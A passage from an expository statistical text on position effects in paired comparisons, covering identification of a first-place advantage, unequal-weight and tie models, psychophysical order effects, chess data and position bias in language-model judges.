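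Software may return a value for b even here. Many programs add a ridge penalty, which pulls the scores towards zero and so selects one of the solutions that fit equally well. If the penalty is slight and applies to the scores but not to b, the program chooses the smallest scores that fit the data, and the baseline's score then equals the average of the candidates' scores. In the example, b would be 0.90, the mean of the two log-odds. The program would attribute the baseline's whole advantage over the average candidate to position, though nothing in the data supports that split.

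There are three ways to repair the design:

- Show the baseline second in some of its comparisons. This measures b directly, on the pairs where it matters.
- Compare X with Y in both orders and subtract the resulting b from the baseline's log-odds. This assumes that first place is worth as much to the baseline as to the candidates.
- Use other judges' scores. Cai and colleagues prove that a judge with too few comparisons of its own can still have an identified order effect if its scores follow a pattern learned from other judges.

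The last option is easiest to see when all the judges share one ranking and differ only in how sharply they distinguish the options. Suppose the other judges place the baseline 1 unit above X and half a unit below Y. The new judge's log-odds should then be a straight-line function of those gaps, and b is the height of the line where the gap is zero. The line through the new judge's two comparisons has a slope of 0.65 and a height of 0.73 at that point. If b is 0.73, the judge prefers Y to the baseline. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the new judge agrees with the others, which the two comparisons cannot test.

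### When the estimate is infinite

The condition describes what could be recovered from exact probabilities, but a finite set of choices can still fail to give a finite estimate. Butler and Whelan show when this happens, using home and away games. Suppose team A beats B at home, B beats C at home and C beats A at home. This closed chain of home wins rules out an infinitely large home disadvantage, which would make at least one of the three results impossible. Similarly, a closed chain of away wins rules out an infinitely large home advantage. Two teams that each beat the other at home are enough to form a chain of home wins.

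If a judge picks the first response every time, like the most one-sided ones in Liu and colleagues' data, b is infinite and the choices contain no information about utilities. A's log-odds are infinite in one order and minus infinity in the other, so their sum is undefined. The BradleyTerry2 guide recommends a bias-reduced form of maximum likelihood for such cases, which always gives finite estimates. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, instead specify in advance how large the utilities are likely to be. Both methods make b finite, but neither can show which responses such a judge prefers.

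### Testing whether the advantage is constant

Showing one pair of options in both orders cannot test the model, because it can fit any two choice rates strictly between 0% and 100%. These include the rates of a chooser who uses position only to break ties.

Three options form three pairs, and presenting each pair in both orders gives six choice probabilities. The model has three free parameters (two utility gaps and b), so it places three testable restrictions on those probabilities. Suppose a chooser picks A over B 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% when B does, and picks B over C 80% of the time when B comes first. These three rates determine the other three. The chooser should pick B over C 50% of the time when C comes first, and A over C 88.9% of the time when A comes first and 66.7% when C does.

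Two of the three restrictions require b to be the same in all three pairs. The third requires the gap between A and C to equal the sum of the other two gaps. If the three values of b differ, the advantage is not constant on the log-odds scale. If they agree but the gaps do not add up, the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about the options, and its failure need not involve position. Beaver and Gokhale's 1975 model gives each pair its own order effect, so with three options it has five free parameters and keeps only the restriction on the gaps.

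When every pair of n options is presented in both orders, the model places n(n − 2) restrictions on the choice probabilities. The BradleyTerry2 guide includes data on seven baseball teams, each of which played all the others at home and away. There are 42 combinations of home and visiting team, and the model has seven free parameters, which leaves 35 restrictions. The model's deviance, a measure of misfit that should be about 35 if the model is correct, is 38.6, so the results are consistent with a constant home advantage.

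The estimated home advantage is 0.30 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.13. It multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35, so the home team would win about 57.5% of games between equal teams. Moving a game from one team's ground to the other's changes the odds by a factor of 1.83, because one team loses the advantage and the other gains it. The full difference between playing at home and away is therefore twice the estimate, or 0.60. Leaving the home advantage out of the model shrinks the estimated gap between each team and the weakest by 2% to 3%. It also raises the deviance by 5.4, and if there were no home advantage, an increase at least that large would occur about 2% of the time.

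A good fit is weak evidence for a constant advantage when the data are sparse. Butler and Whelan say that a single home effect often fits sports results, but that there may be too few games to show that teams differ in their home advantage. In the baseball data, each combination of home and visiting team has only a handful of games. Milwaukee, for example, hosted each opponent six or seven times. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) writes that researchers rarely adopt the standard models of order effects and ties because they fit real data poorly. He proposes a model for chess in which the order effect can grow with the players' strength.

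Bradley reports that the basic model, without an order effect, usually fits data from food and consumer tests. His test of fit compares it with a model that gives each pair its own choice probability, regardless of which option comes first. For one experiment with four versions of a product and 372 judgments, the test statistic is 2.02 with two restrictions, which shows no sign of misfit. But this test cannot rule out an order effect, because it combines the two orders.

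Even a large constant order effect would be almost undetectable in choice rates averaged over the two orders. Suppose coming first adds b = 1 to an option's utility, A's utility is 1 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's. The chooser picks A over B 88.1% of the time when A comes first and 50% when B does, a swap asymmetry of 38 points. Averaged over the two orders, A beats B 69.0% of the time, B beats C 69.0% of the time and A beats C 84.2% of the time. From the first two averages, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 83.3% for A over C. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged rates almost never satisfy the model exactly when b is not zero, but detecting a discrepancy of less than one point would take thousands of trials, so the two orders have to be analysed separately.

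### What survives without a known link function

The direction of preference can be recovered without assuming a logistic curve. If g is A's utility minus B's and b is the advantage of coming first, the probability of picking A is F(g + b) when A comes first and F(g − b) when B does. We need only assume that F is strictly increasing and symmetric, so that 1 − F(x) = F(−x). The probability of picking B when B comes first is then F(b − g). Since F is strictly increasing, A is more likely to be picked in first place than B is in first place if and only if g + b > b − g, which means g is positive.

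This is equivalent to A's order-averaged probability exceeding one half. The 80/50 chooser picks A 80% of the time when A is first and B 50% of the time when B is first, so A has the higher utility. The proof compares only the two orders of one pair, so it would hold even if b varied from pair to pair, provided that being first added the same amount to either option's utility within a pair.

Two other conclusions don't depend on which curve is used. First place helps if A wins more often when it comes first than when it comes second. If A wins more than half the time in both orders, its utility advantage is greater than the order effect. For the 80/50 chooser, A wins exactly half the time when it comes second, so g and b are equal under any symmetric curve, although their common value is unknown.

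The average must give both orders equal weight. A chooser with a logistic curve, a utility gap of 0.5 in favour of A and a first-position advantage of b = 1 picks A 81.8% of the time when A comes first and 37.8% when A comes second, for an average of 59.8%. If A comes first in only a fifth of the trials, its overall win rate is 46.6%, and it appears to be the worse option.

When both orders get equal weight and b is constant, the order-averaged probabilities follow a common-link model. The average of F(g + b) and F(g − b) increases with the utility gap g, and reversing the sign of g turns the average into one minus its former value. The average is therefore a symmetric link function, and if F is logistic, it is flatter in the middle than F. A larger averaged probability means a larger utility gap, even between different pairs, but calculating the size of a gap requires knowing the link function.

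Averaging over order makes it possible to use ranking results that leave out order effects. In *Partially Identified Rankings from Pairwise Interactions*, Crippa and Fedchenko (2024) study what win rates reveal about a ranking when the link function is unknown. They point out that their assumptions exclude home advantage, because every contest between the same two opponents must have the same probabilities. If a fair coin toss decides the order of each trial and the analyst ignores the order, every trial between A and B has the same probability, which is the average over the two orders.

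Crippa and Fedchenko find that when some pairs are never compared, which options can be ranked depends on whether the curve is known. If it is known, a connected network of comparisons is enough to rank all the options, because a researcher can add up the utility gaps along a chain. If it is unknown, the researcher can be sure of the order of two options only if they were compared directly or share an opponent. A shared opponent is enough because the two options' win rates against it are comparable. If A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A has the higher utility under any increasing curve.

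With a longer chain of comparisons, the order of two options can depend on which curve is assumed. Suppose that, averaged over both orders, A beats C 90% of the time, D beats C 80% of the time and B beats D 70% of the time, and there are no other comparisons. A's utility gap over C comes from one comparison, while B's is the sum of two smaller gaps. If the averaged rates follow a logistic curve, the gaps are 2.20 for A and 2.23 for B, so B is slightly ahead. If they follow the Cauchy curve, the gaps are 3.08 and 2.10, so A is well ahead. Comparing A with B directly, in both orders, would show which is ahead without assuming either curve.

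## What changes when the position effect depends on the options?

The constant-advantage model gives every option the same bonus b for coming first. But position might help some options more than others, or help good options and hurt bad ones. When A and B are shown in both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds of choosing A is the utility gap averaged over the orders, and half their difference is the order effect for that pair. If order effects differ between pairs by more than chance would produce, position interacts with the options. What we can infer about utilities from the choices then depends on whether the order effect varies with the individual options, with how good the pair is overall, or with the utility gap between the two.

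### A separate bonus for each option

The two-scale model, which values each option separately in first and second place, allows every option its own bonus. If v stands for the first-place values and w for the second-place values, the log-odds that option i, shown first, beats option j are

v(i) − w(j)

and option i's bonus for coming first is v(i) − w(i).

Butler and Whelan use the model for sports, treating each team as two competitors, one at home and one on the road. A league of t teams then has 2t strengths, one of them redundant. The fitted strengths make each team's expected home and road wins equal its actual home and road wins. A team that wins every home game therefore gets an infinite home strength, however often it loses away. *The Order-Dependent Luce Model* applies the same idea to longer menus, such as ballots and supermarket shelves. An option's chance of being chosen is proportional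 to its utility, which depends on its position in the menu.

Consider three options with these values:

| Option | First place, v | Second place, w | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A comes first against B, the log-odds of picking A are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the chooser picks A 82% of the time. When B comes first, the log-odds of picking B are 1 − 0 = 1, and the chooser picks B 73% of the time. So each usually beats the other when it comes first. Comparisons with C show that A is better than B when shown first but worse when shown second. When shown first, A beats C 88% of the time and B beats C 73%. When shown second, A beats C 50% of the time and B beats C 62%.

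With three options, a researcher can recover both scales, up to one constant added to every value. To find A's bonus, for example:

1. Take the log-odds that A, shown first, beats C (2), and subtract the log-odds that B, shown first, beats C (1). On the first-place scale, A is 1 above B.
2. Add the log-odds that B, shown first, beats A (1). The total is 2, which is v(A) − w(A).

This total is also the log-odds that A in first place would be chosen over an exact copy of itself in second place. In general, a researcher can list every option twice, once for each position, and link two entries whenever the chooser compared them in those positions. The design identifies both scales if every entry can be reached from every other by following links.

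Knowing v and w exactly does not determine which option the chooser values more. If second place is neutral and first place adds value, then w is the utility and B is better. If first place is neutral and second place takes value away, then v is the utility and A is better. Each position may also contribute part of the difference. If a share k of each option's bonus counts as its own utility, A's utility is 2k and B's is 0.5 + 0.5k, so A is better when k is above one third and B is better when k is below it. The choice probabilities are the same for every k, so more comparisons of this kind cannot identify k.

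Averaging log-odds over the two orders sets k to one half. It ranks the options by v + w, which is 2 for A and 1.5 for B, and gives a gap of 0.25 in A's favour. This is a convention for dividing the bonus. It has a practical meaning in a league where every team plays half its games at home, because v + w describes strength over the whole schedule, but a person choosing between two products has no such schedule. The averaged log-odds also satisfy the Bradley–Terry product rule exactly, so testing that rule on them would not detect that the two scales disagree.

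If A is above B on both scales, A ranks higher for every share from zero to one. A researcher can check this by pairing A and B separately with the same rival, once in first place and once in second. If A does better than B in both positions, the ranking does not depend on the share.

Testing whether bonuses belong to individual options requires at least four options. If they do, a pair's order effect is half the sum of its two options' bonuses, which is 1.25 for A and B. With three options there are three order effects and three bonuses, so some set of bonuses always fits. With a fourth option, D, the order effects of A–B and C–D must add up to the same total as those of A–C and B–D, and as those of A–D and B–C. If these totals differ, something about the particular pairing also matters.

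### Unequal weights for the first and second option

The psychologist Åke Hellström developed a more restrictive model for comparisons of sensations such as loudness. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, present its full form. People compare two blends, each combining a stimulus with a reference level, which is roughly the magnitude they have come to expect. The first stimulus has weight s1 in its blend and the second has weight s2, with the reference levels making up the rest. Applied to log-odds, and with the reference levels absorbed into a constant, the model becomes

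log-odds that i, shown first, beats j = s1·u(i) − s2·u(j) + b

The original equation describes a felt difference between two stimuli, so using it for the log-odds of a choice is an extra assumption. To see what it implies, take a pair A and B:

- When A comes first, its log-odds are s1·u(A) − s2·u(B) + b.
- When B comes first, A's log-odds are s2·u(A) − s1·u(B) − b.
- Half the sum is (s1 + s2)/2 × (u(A) − u(B)), which is proportional to the utility gap.
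- Half the difference is (s1 − s2) × (u(A) + u(B))/2 + b, which depends on the average utility of the pair.

Unequal weights therefore leave the averaged gaps correct, apart from a common scale factor, however large the order effect is. This model is a special case of the two-scale model, with v and w both straight-line functions of the same utility. If both weights are positive, the two scales rank the options the same way, and how the bonus is divided does not affect the ranking.

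In the next table, s1 is 1.2, s2 is 0.8 and b is zero. A is always 1 unit better than B.

| Utilities of A and B | Picks A, A first | Picks A, B first | Averaged gap | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 88% | 50% | 1 | +1 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 73% | 73% | 1 | 0 |
| −2 and −3 | 50% | 88% | 1 | −1 |

Coming first helps an option in the good pair and hurts it by the same amount in the bad pair. A researcher who fitted a single position effect b to all three pairs would estimate it as zero and might conclude that order has no effect, although two of the pairs have swap asymmetries of 38 points.

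Utility gaps alone can't show whether a person likes or dislikes the options, and the sign of the order effect can't either. The sign shows whether a pair is above or below the level at which order stops mattering, and that level depends on both the reference level and any general bias towards one position. With b = 0.4 and the same weights, the order effect would vanish at a utility of −1 instead of 0. The choices identify this level only relative to the options.

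### Attractive and unattractive options

In 2012 Mats Englund and Hellström reported an order effect on preferences that changes sign in this way. They printed the names of two everyday things, such as apple and pear or headache and stomach ache, at the left and right margins of a page. Participants compared the two by marking one of six statements, which ranged from liking the left item much more than the right to liking it much less. They also separately rated how much they liked each item. People tended to favour the left item when both were attractive and the right item when both were unattractive, and the effect changed in proportion to the pair's average rating. A constant b cannot reproduce this, because it favours the same side in every pair.

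Englund and Hellström varied position, but the wording seems to have caused the effect. Two follow-up experiments in 2013 used 24 pairs of the same kind. In the first, 168 participants again saw the items side by side, but they answered by marking a statement with an arrow pointing to the item they preferred. The link with attractiveness disappeared, and the left and right items had almost identical weights. In the second, 174 participants saw one item above the other, with the original statements between them. The link returned, and the upper item had the greater weight. People may pay more attention to the item a sentence is about, such as the apple in "Apple I like more than pear".

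The effect is small. In the second follow-up, the weights differed by 0.071. For two items at the very top of the liking scale, that moves the average answer by about a fifth of the distance between neighbouring statements. With recorded tunes, the direction is the opposite. S. D. Koh found in 1967 that listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant musical excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones, which implies a greater weight for the second. Later experiments estimated the weights for seven-note jingles and for coloured patterns:

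| Comparison | First weight divided by second |
|---|---|
| Items named in a sentence, one above the other | 1.11 |
| Items side by side, answered with arrows | 0.99 |
| Coloured patterns side by side | 0.97 |
| Coloured patterns one after the other | 0.88 |
| Jingles one after the other | 0.72 |

The two ratios closest to 1 come from side-by-side displays with no wording to direct the comparison, and neither differs reliably from 1. When stimuli appear in sequence, memory of the first may fade, which would explain its lower weight. The ratio therefore depends on how the stimuli are presented, and an estimate from one method may have the wrong sign for another.

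Carney and Banaji (2012) report evidence in *First Is Best* against the idea that first place only exaggerates how good or bad an option is. In one of their experiments, people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer items shown in quick succession. In another, coming first increased preference even for a negative option, a criminal. This result is hard to explain with unequal weights alone, but a positive b could outweigh their effect. If b is 1.5 in the example above, the order effect is 2.5 for the good pair and still 0.5 for the bad one. Testing for unequal weights means comparing the size of the order effect across good and bad pairs, since its sign may be the same in both.

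### Type A and Type B effects

Experiments on perception test the weights more directly, because the experimenter controls the magnitudes. On each trial, a participant compares a fixed standard with a stimulus that varies from trial to trial, and says which is longer, louder or heavier. Psychologists distinguish two order effects in these experiments. The Type A effect, also called the time-order error, is a tendency to judge the first of two equal stimuli as larger or smaller than the second, which Gustav Fechner described in 1860. The Type B effect is a difference in how easily people notice small differences, depending on whether the standard comes first or second.

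A constant b can produce a Type A effect but no Type B effect, because it shifts the curve relating the comparison's magnitude to the participant's answers but leaves the curve equally steep in both orders. With unequal weights, a change in the comparison is multiplied by s1 when the comparison comes first and by s2 when it comes second. The difference threshold, the change needed for a participant to be right 75% of the time, is inversely proportional to that weight. With weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and a logistic curve, the threshold is 0.92 when the comparison comes first and 1.37 when it comes second.

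A 2024 meta-analysis pooled experiments that reported separate thresholds for the two orders. For durations, the threshold was 0.61 standard deviations lower when the standard came first (95% interval 0.40 to 0.82). For standards of half a second or less, the difference was only 0.23, with an interval that included zero. For other stimuli, such as brightness and line length, the difference was 0.86 (0.65 to 1.07), based on only seven results. A lower threshold with the standard first means that the second stimulus usually has the greater weight, as in the experiments with jingles.

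Some of the apparent effect could come from how researchers estimate thresholds. Lapid, Ulrich and Rammsayer found higher thresholds in a two-alternative forced-choice task, which can mix the two orders, than in a reminder task, where the standard always comes first. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana reanalysed this influential data set in *Reminder and 2AFC tasks provide similar estimates of the difference limen* (2010). They corrected what they considered a mistake in the original estimates, allowed for lapses of attention, and found only minimal differences between the tasks. In a 2012 correction to that paper, they fixed an error of their own in the treatment of lapses, which they said did not change the conclusion.

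Their criticism is more about the size of the effect in one data set than about whether the effect exists. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana themselves write in *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* that thresholds vary with the order of presentation. The meta-analysis also combined experiments that had used many estimation methods, and a single faulty method could not easily have produced the same pattern in all of them. However, its studies were found by following references from known papers on the subject, so it may have missed experiments that found no effect.

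A second dispute is over whether thresholds can be lower when the standard comes second. According to the internal reference model, people compare the second stimulus with a running mixture of the first stimulus and earlier ones. This mixture dilutes the first stimulus but not the second, so thresholds should always be lower when the standard comes first. Hellström and colleagues tested this with sounds and with intervals between flashes of light, using standards of 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 milliseconds. With short standards, they found lower thresholds when the standard came second. Unequal weights can explain this result, but the internal reference model cannot.

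That finding may depend on the procedure. The team used a staircase, which makes the comparison longer or shorter after each answer until the participant is right about 75% of the time. In *The Positive Type B Effect as a Procedural Artefact from Biased Staircases*, Ellinghaus, Kelber and colleagues simulated staircases with very short standards and found that the combination inflates the threshold in one order. They also ran two experiments with fixed sets of comparison durations, and the reversed effect did not appear. They have so far presented this work only as a conference abstract. If they are right, sensation weighting loses an advantage over the internal reference model, but both models still contradict a constant b.

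Evidence for a common source of the Type A and Type B effects extends beyond short durations. In a 1979 loudness experiment, Hellström fitted two weights and a constant separately in each of 16 conditions. The constants were almost a straight-line function of the weights, as the model requires if one mechanism produces both effects. In their third experiment, Hellström and colleagues mixed two standard durations in the same block of trials. They expected this to shift the reference level and therefore the Type A effect, and the effect shifted as predicted.

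If the same holds for preferences, a pair's order effect depends on the other options in the study. For example, the pair with utilities 3 and 2 had an order effect of 1 when the reference level was 0. If a researcher adds better options and the reference level rises to 2, the order effect falls to 0.2, although neither option in the pair has changed. An estimate of b from one set of options might then be wrong for another, even with the same people and layout.

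### Strong and weak chess players

Glickman lets the advantage of playing White, who moves first, change with the average strength of the two players. Setting draws aside, White's log-odds of winning are White's strength minus Black's, plus (a0 + a1 × average strength)/2. Multiplying this out gives White's strength a weight of 1 + a1/4 and Black's a weight of 1 − a1/4, so this is the unequal-weights model in another notation.

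He fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. The estimate of a1 is 0.037, which gives weights of 1.009 and 0.991. White wins 54.5% of the games that have a winner when both players are of average strength. White wins 55.4% when both are 2 units stronger, which is about 350 points on the usual rating scale. The 95% interval for a1 runs from 0.000 to 0.074, so the evidence that strength matters is weak and any effect is small.

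Glickman's comparison of models appears to give much stronger support than the interval for a1, but two inconsistencies suggest that its scores are unreliable here and that the interval is the better guide. The comparison uses the deviance information criterion, a measure of misfit on which lower scores are better and a difference of 2 or 3 already counts as support. The full model scores 43,821, and the same model with a constant advantage for White scores 44,086. A coefficient whose interval touches zero should improve the score by only a few points, not 265. The model with no advantage for White scores 43,956, better than the model with a constant advantage, even though the estimates show a clear advantage.

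### An order effect that depends on the gap

Position might also matter more, or less, as the difference between the options grows. Let L(g) be the log-odds that the first option wins when its utility exceeds the second's by g. If A is better than B by g, A's log-odds are L(g) when it comes first and −L(−g) when it comes second. The averaged gap and the order effect are then

- utility part: (L(g) − L(−g))/2
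- order part: (L(g) + L(−g))/2

Any function L splits in exactly one way into a utility part, which changes sign when the better and worse options trade places, and an order part, which stays the same. With a constant advantage, the utility part is g and the order part is b.

The ranking survives if the utility part is positive whenever g is positive. This requires only that the better option wins more often when it is first than the worse option does when it is first, which is true of any L that rises with g. The ranking fails if the amount first place adds to the worse option's log-odds exceeds the amount it adds to the better option's by more than twice the gap. Choices alone cannot reveal this failure, because someone who preferred the other option could make exactly the same choices.

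Recovering the size of a gap takes a stronger assumption, because the utility part may be some unknown function of g. Suppose a chooser takes the first option without looking on 20% of trials and follows the Bradley–Terry model on the rest. For gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the utility parts are 0.82, 1.56 and 2.20. Their order is correct, but they understate every gap, the largest one most. A researcher who assumed that position simply adds to the log-odds would report 2.20 for the largest gap, while one who knew about the inattentive trials would report 3.

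In principle, the mistake is detectable from the data. If A is 1 above B and B is 2 above C, the utility parts for those pairs add up to 2.38, but the utility part for A and C is 2.20. With 1,000 trials in each order of each pair, this mismatch of 0.18 is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is hard to detect.

### Why close pairs reverse more often

Verdicts on close pairs reverse more often when the options trade places, and it is tempting to conclude that position has a stronger effect on close decisions. That conclusion does not follow. A constant b of 1 produces the same pattern, with a swap asymmetry that falls from 46 points at a gap of 0 to 10 points at a gap of 3. Close pairs can even reverse more often when the order effect is smallest for them, as it is for the chooser who takes the first option without looking on 20% of trials:

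| Utility gap | Reversal rate | Swap asymmetry | Order effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 20 points | 0.41 |
| 1 | 45% | 20 points | 0.48 |
| 2 | 33% | 20 points | 0.69 |
| 3 | 26% | 20 points | 1.03 |

This chooser's swap asymmetry is the same at every gap, but its order effect on the log-odds scale more than doubles as the gap grows, while its reversal rate halves. A constant swap asymmetry therefore does not by itself show that the order effect is constant. Shi and colleagues found that language-model judges show more position bias when two answers are close in quality. This finding is compatible with an order effect b that stays constant, shrinks or rises as the gap grows.

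A sound test compares order effects pair by pair on the log-odds scale and allows for the less precise estimates from lopsided pairs. If b is 1 and each pair has 100 trials in each order, the standard error of the order effect is about 0.16 when the options are equal and 0.41 when the gap is 3. An order effect that fell by half between those two pairs would therefore be hard to distinguish from a constant one.

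Whether the position effect appears to vary with the options also depends on the link function. Suppose a chooser follows Thurstone's normal curve, and being first adds a constant advantage of 0.6 on that curve's scale. Converted to log-odds, the order effect is 0.97 when the options are equal and 1.47 when the utility gap is 2. An analyst who assumed a logistic curve would therefore find an interaction that disappears under a normal curve. A change of sign is more informative because it rules out a constant advantage under any increasing curve. If first place raises A's chance of beating B but lowers C's chance of beating D, the constant would have to be positive for one pair and negative for the other.

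## Do choosers value a position, or only use it to settle ties?

A constant advantage for the first option may mean that the chooser values first place, or only that they take the first option out of habit when the two are too close to call. In a forced choice, where the chooser must name one option, this habit can produce exactly the same probabilities as a real bonus for first place.

### A habit that imitates a bonus

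Let g be A's utility minus B's. Suppose that on each trial the chooser feels a difference between the options equal to g plus random noise with distribution F (the link function). If the felt difference is smaller than a threshold t in either direction, the chooser is undecided and always takes the first option.

- When A comes first, the chooser picks A unless B feels better by more than t. The probability is F(g + t).
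- When B comes first, the chooser picks A only if A feels better by more than t. The probability is F(g − t).

These are the formulas for an additive order effect with b = t. A researcher therefore cannot use forced-choice rates to distinguish this chooser from one who values first place, regardless of the options or the number of choices collected.

For the chooser who picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, a logistic curve gives a utility gap of 0.69 between A and B. First place either adds 0.69 to an option's utility or decides the choice whenever the felt difference is smaller than 0.69. If it only decides these close cases, the chooser prefers A on 50% of trials, prefers B on 20% and is undecided on 30%. The chooser takes whichever option comes first on every undecided trial, so the swap asymmetry of 30 points equals the share of undecided trials.

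A less rigid chooser might take the first option with probability c when undecided. The probability of picking A when A comes first is then

c·F(g + t) + (1 − c)·F(g − t)

and when B comes first, c and 1 − c trade places. The swap asymmetry is 2c − 1 times the share of undecided trials, so it is zero for a chooser who guesses evenly, however often they are undecided. The average over the two orders is (F(g + t) + F(g − t))/2, whatever the value of c. Counting each undecided trial as half a win for each option would give the same figure.

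The extra parameter makes the size of the utility gap uncertain. The 80/50 table also fits a chooser who is undecided on 60% of trials and takes the first option on three quarters of those (c = 0.75), with a threshold of 1.78 and a gap of 1.16 instead of 0.69. Any c above five sevenths fits the table, and the implied gap grows without limit as c falls towards five sevenths. The two percentages therefore show that A is better but put no upper limit on how much better.

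### Inattention and head starts

Some choosers may not compare the options at all on some trials. If they take the first option on those trials, the swap asymmetry equals the share of trials on which they do so, however far apart the options are in value. For a chooser who takes the first option without looking 20% of the time, the asymmetry is always 20 percentage points. A chooser who uses position only to settle ties shows almost no asymmetry when one option is far better than the other.

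Evidence-accumulation models describe how a decision develops over time. In the simplest, the diffusion model, a running total of evidence starts midway between two boundaries, one for each option. The total moves randomly but drifts on average towards the better option's boundary, and the chooser picks the option whose boundary the total reaches first. If the drift speed is proportional to the utility gap, the choice probability is a logistic function of that gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

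Position can enter this process in two ways. It may add a constant amount to the drift in favour of the first option, which adds a constant b to the log-odds. Or the total may start closer to the first option's boundary, like a runner with a head start. If k is the size of the head start, as a share of the distance from the midpoint to the boundary, the order effect on the log-odds scale at a gap of g is

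k·g + log[(1 − e^(−(1 + k)g)) / (1 − e^(−(1 − k)g))]

The order effect is log[(1 + k)/(1 − k)] for equal options and close to k·g for large gaps, so it grows with the gap. This is because the worse option wins only if noise carries the total all the way against the drift. The chance of that falls exponentially with the distance, so changing the distance matters most when the drift is strong.

A head start still cancels when a researcher averages A's log-odds over the two orders. The average is exactly g, as it is with a constant b, even though the order effect varies. Inattention does not cancel this way.

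Both kinds of bias can contribute to the same shift in people's answers. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* fitted an accumulation model to people's judgments of facial expressions after they had adapted to happy or sad faces, and divided the resulting shift between drift and the decision boundaries. Drift accounted for more of the shift in both experiments, but the boundaries also contributed systematically. Moving both boundaries in the same direction has the same effect as moving the starting point.

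### What separates the mechanisms

Every chooser in the next table has a swap asymmetry of 20 points between equal options, which is an order effect of 0.41 on the log-odds scale. The table also shows the effect for pairs that are easier to decide, using a logistic curve throughout.

| Mechanism | Order effect, gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Swap asymmetry, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values first place, has a biased drift, or always takes the first option when undecided | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 4 points |
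| Takes the first option on three quarters of undecided trials | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 4 points |
| Has a head start for the first option | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 6 points |
| Takes the first option without looking on 20% of trials | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 20 points |

Inattention can be detected with few trials on easy pairs. With 100 trials in each order at a gap of 3, the standard error of the swap asymmetry is 3 to 5 points, so 20 points is easy to tell from 4. A head start is harder to detect. Even with 1,000 trials in each order at the same gap, the difference between 0.67 and 0.41 is only a little over two standard errors. The first two rows are practically indistinguishable, since they would be only about one standard error apart with 10,000 trials in each order.

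Response times can help distinguish a biased drift from a head start when the choice rates are too similar. In the simple diffusion model with a biased drift, the average decision time for a given pair in a given order is the same whichever option is chosen. A head start makes choices of the first option faster. With equal options and the head start in the table (k = 0.2), they take about three quarters as long as choices of the second.

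The other two mechanisms make looser predictions. Someone who takes the first option only after failing to decide should be slow on those trials, while someone who never looks at the second option should be fast. Recorded times also include reading and pressing a key, which a researcher has to separate from the decision. A language model that answers with a single letter has no comparable time to measure.

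### Adding a "no preference" answer

The most direct way to separate a position bonus from a tie-breaking habit is to let the chooser say that neither option is better. The three choosers here have the same utility gap of 0.69. In a forced choice, all three would pick A about 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, if the third splits undecided trials evenly.

| Chooser | A first: A / no preference / B | B first: A / no preference / B |
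|---|---|---|
| Settles ties by position | 50% / 30% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 20% |
| Values first place, never undecided | 80% / 0% / 20% | 50% / 0% / 50% |
| Values first place, sometimes undecided | 71% / 16% / 13% | 38% / 24% / 38% |

The tie-breaker's order effect disappears once it can report a tie by answering "no preference". For the other two choosers, the ratio of A's wins to B's still depends on the order. The test for tie-breaking is therefore whether order affects the decisive answers, since the number of "no preference" answers alone is not enough.

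Statisticians have two standard models for such data. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 is the undecided-zone model with a logistic curve. If π is again an option's worth, A wins with probability π(A) / (π(A) + θπ(B)), where θ is e^t, and B's chance is the same formula with A and B swapped. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie.

The other is Davidson's model of 1970. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, give its three outcomes, a win for A, a win for B and a tie, probabilities in the proportions

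π(A) : π(B) : ν√(π(A)π(B))

where ν sets how common ties are. Two equal options tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). If a researcher discards the ties, the remaining answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The fitted worths depend on each option's number of wins plus half its number of ties, so a tie counts as half a win here too.

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both fit the tie-breaker's 50/30/20 split perfectly, but the utility gap is 0.69 under Rao–Kupper and 0.92, the natural logarithm of 5/2, under Davidson. If the chooser must answer and takes the first option in every tie, the order effect under Rao–Kupper is 0.69 at every utility gap. Under Davidson's model, fitted to the same data, it rises from 0.67 for equal options to 0.93 at a gap of 3. The exact match between taking the first option in ties and adding a constant bonus for first position therefore depends on a fixed threshold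 for indecision.

Either model can include a real advantage for the first position. In Davidson's model, for example, a researcher can multiply the first option's worth by a factor γ in the first proportion and leave the tie term unchanged. The decisive answers then determine γ, and the ties determine ν. Even a single pair, presented in both orders, gives four independent proportions for three unknowns: the utility gap, γ and ν.

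### Undecided responses in experiments on perception

Psychologists have argued about the third answer for much longer than market researchers or computer scientists have. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) report that Fechner and most early psychophysicists allowed it. It fell out of use with the arrival of signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as a comparison between a noisy signal and a cut-off.

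García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point to a contradiction in the usual practice. The standard theory of forced choice assumes that observers can always tell which stimulus is stronger, but the standard theory of "same or different" judgments assumes that the same observers cannot detect small differences. Experimenters also routinely tell people in forced-choice tasks to guess when they are unsure.

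Their own model sets two boundaries on the felt difference between the stimuli, taken as the second minus the first. The observer judges the first stimulus stronger if the difference is below the lower boundary, judges the second stronger if it is above the upper boundary, and is undecided in between. The boundaries need not be equally far from zero. In one of their illustrations, they are at −2 and 1, with noise of variance 1 in each stimulus. If two stimuli felt equal on average, the observer would answer "first" 8% of the time and "second" 24% of the time, and would be undecided 68% of the time.

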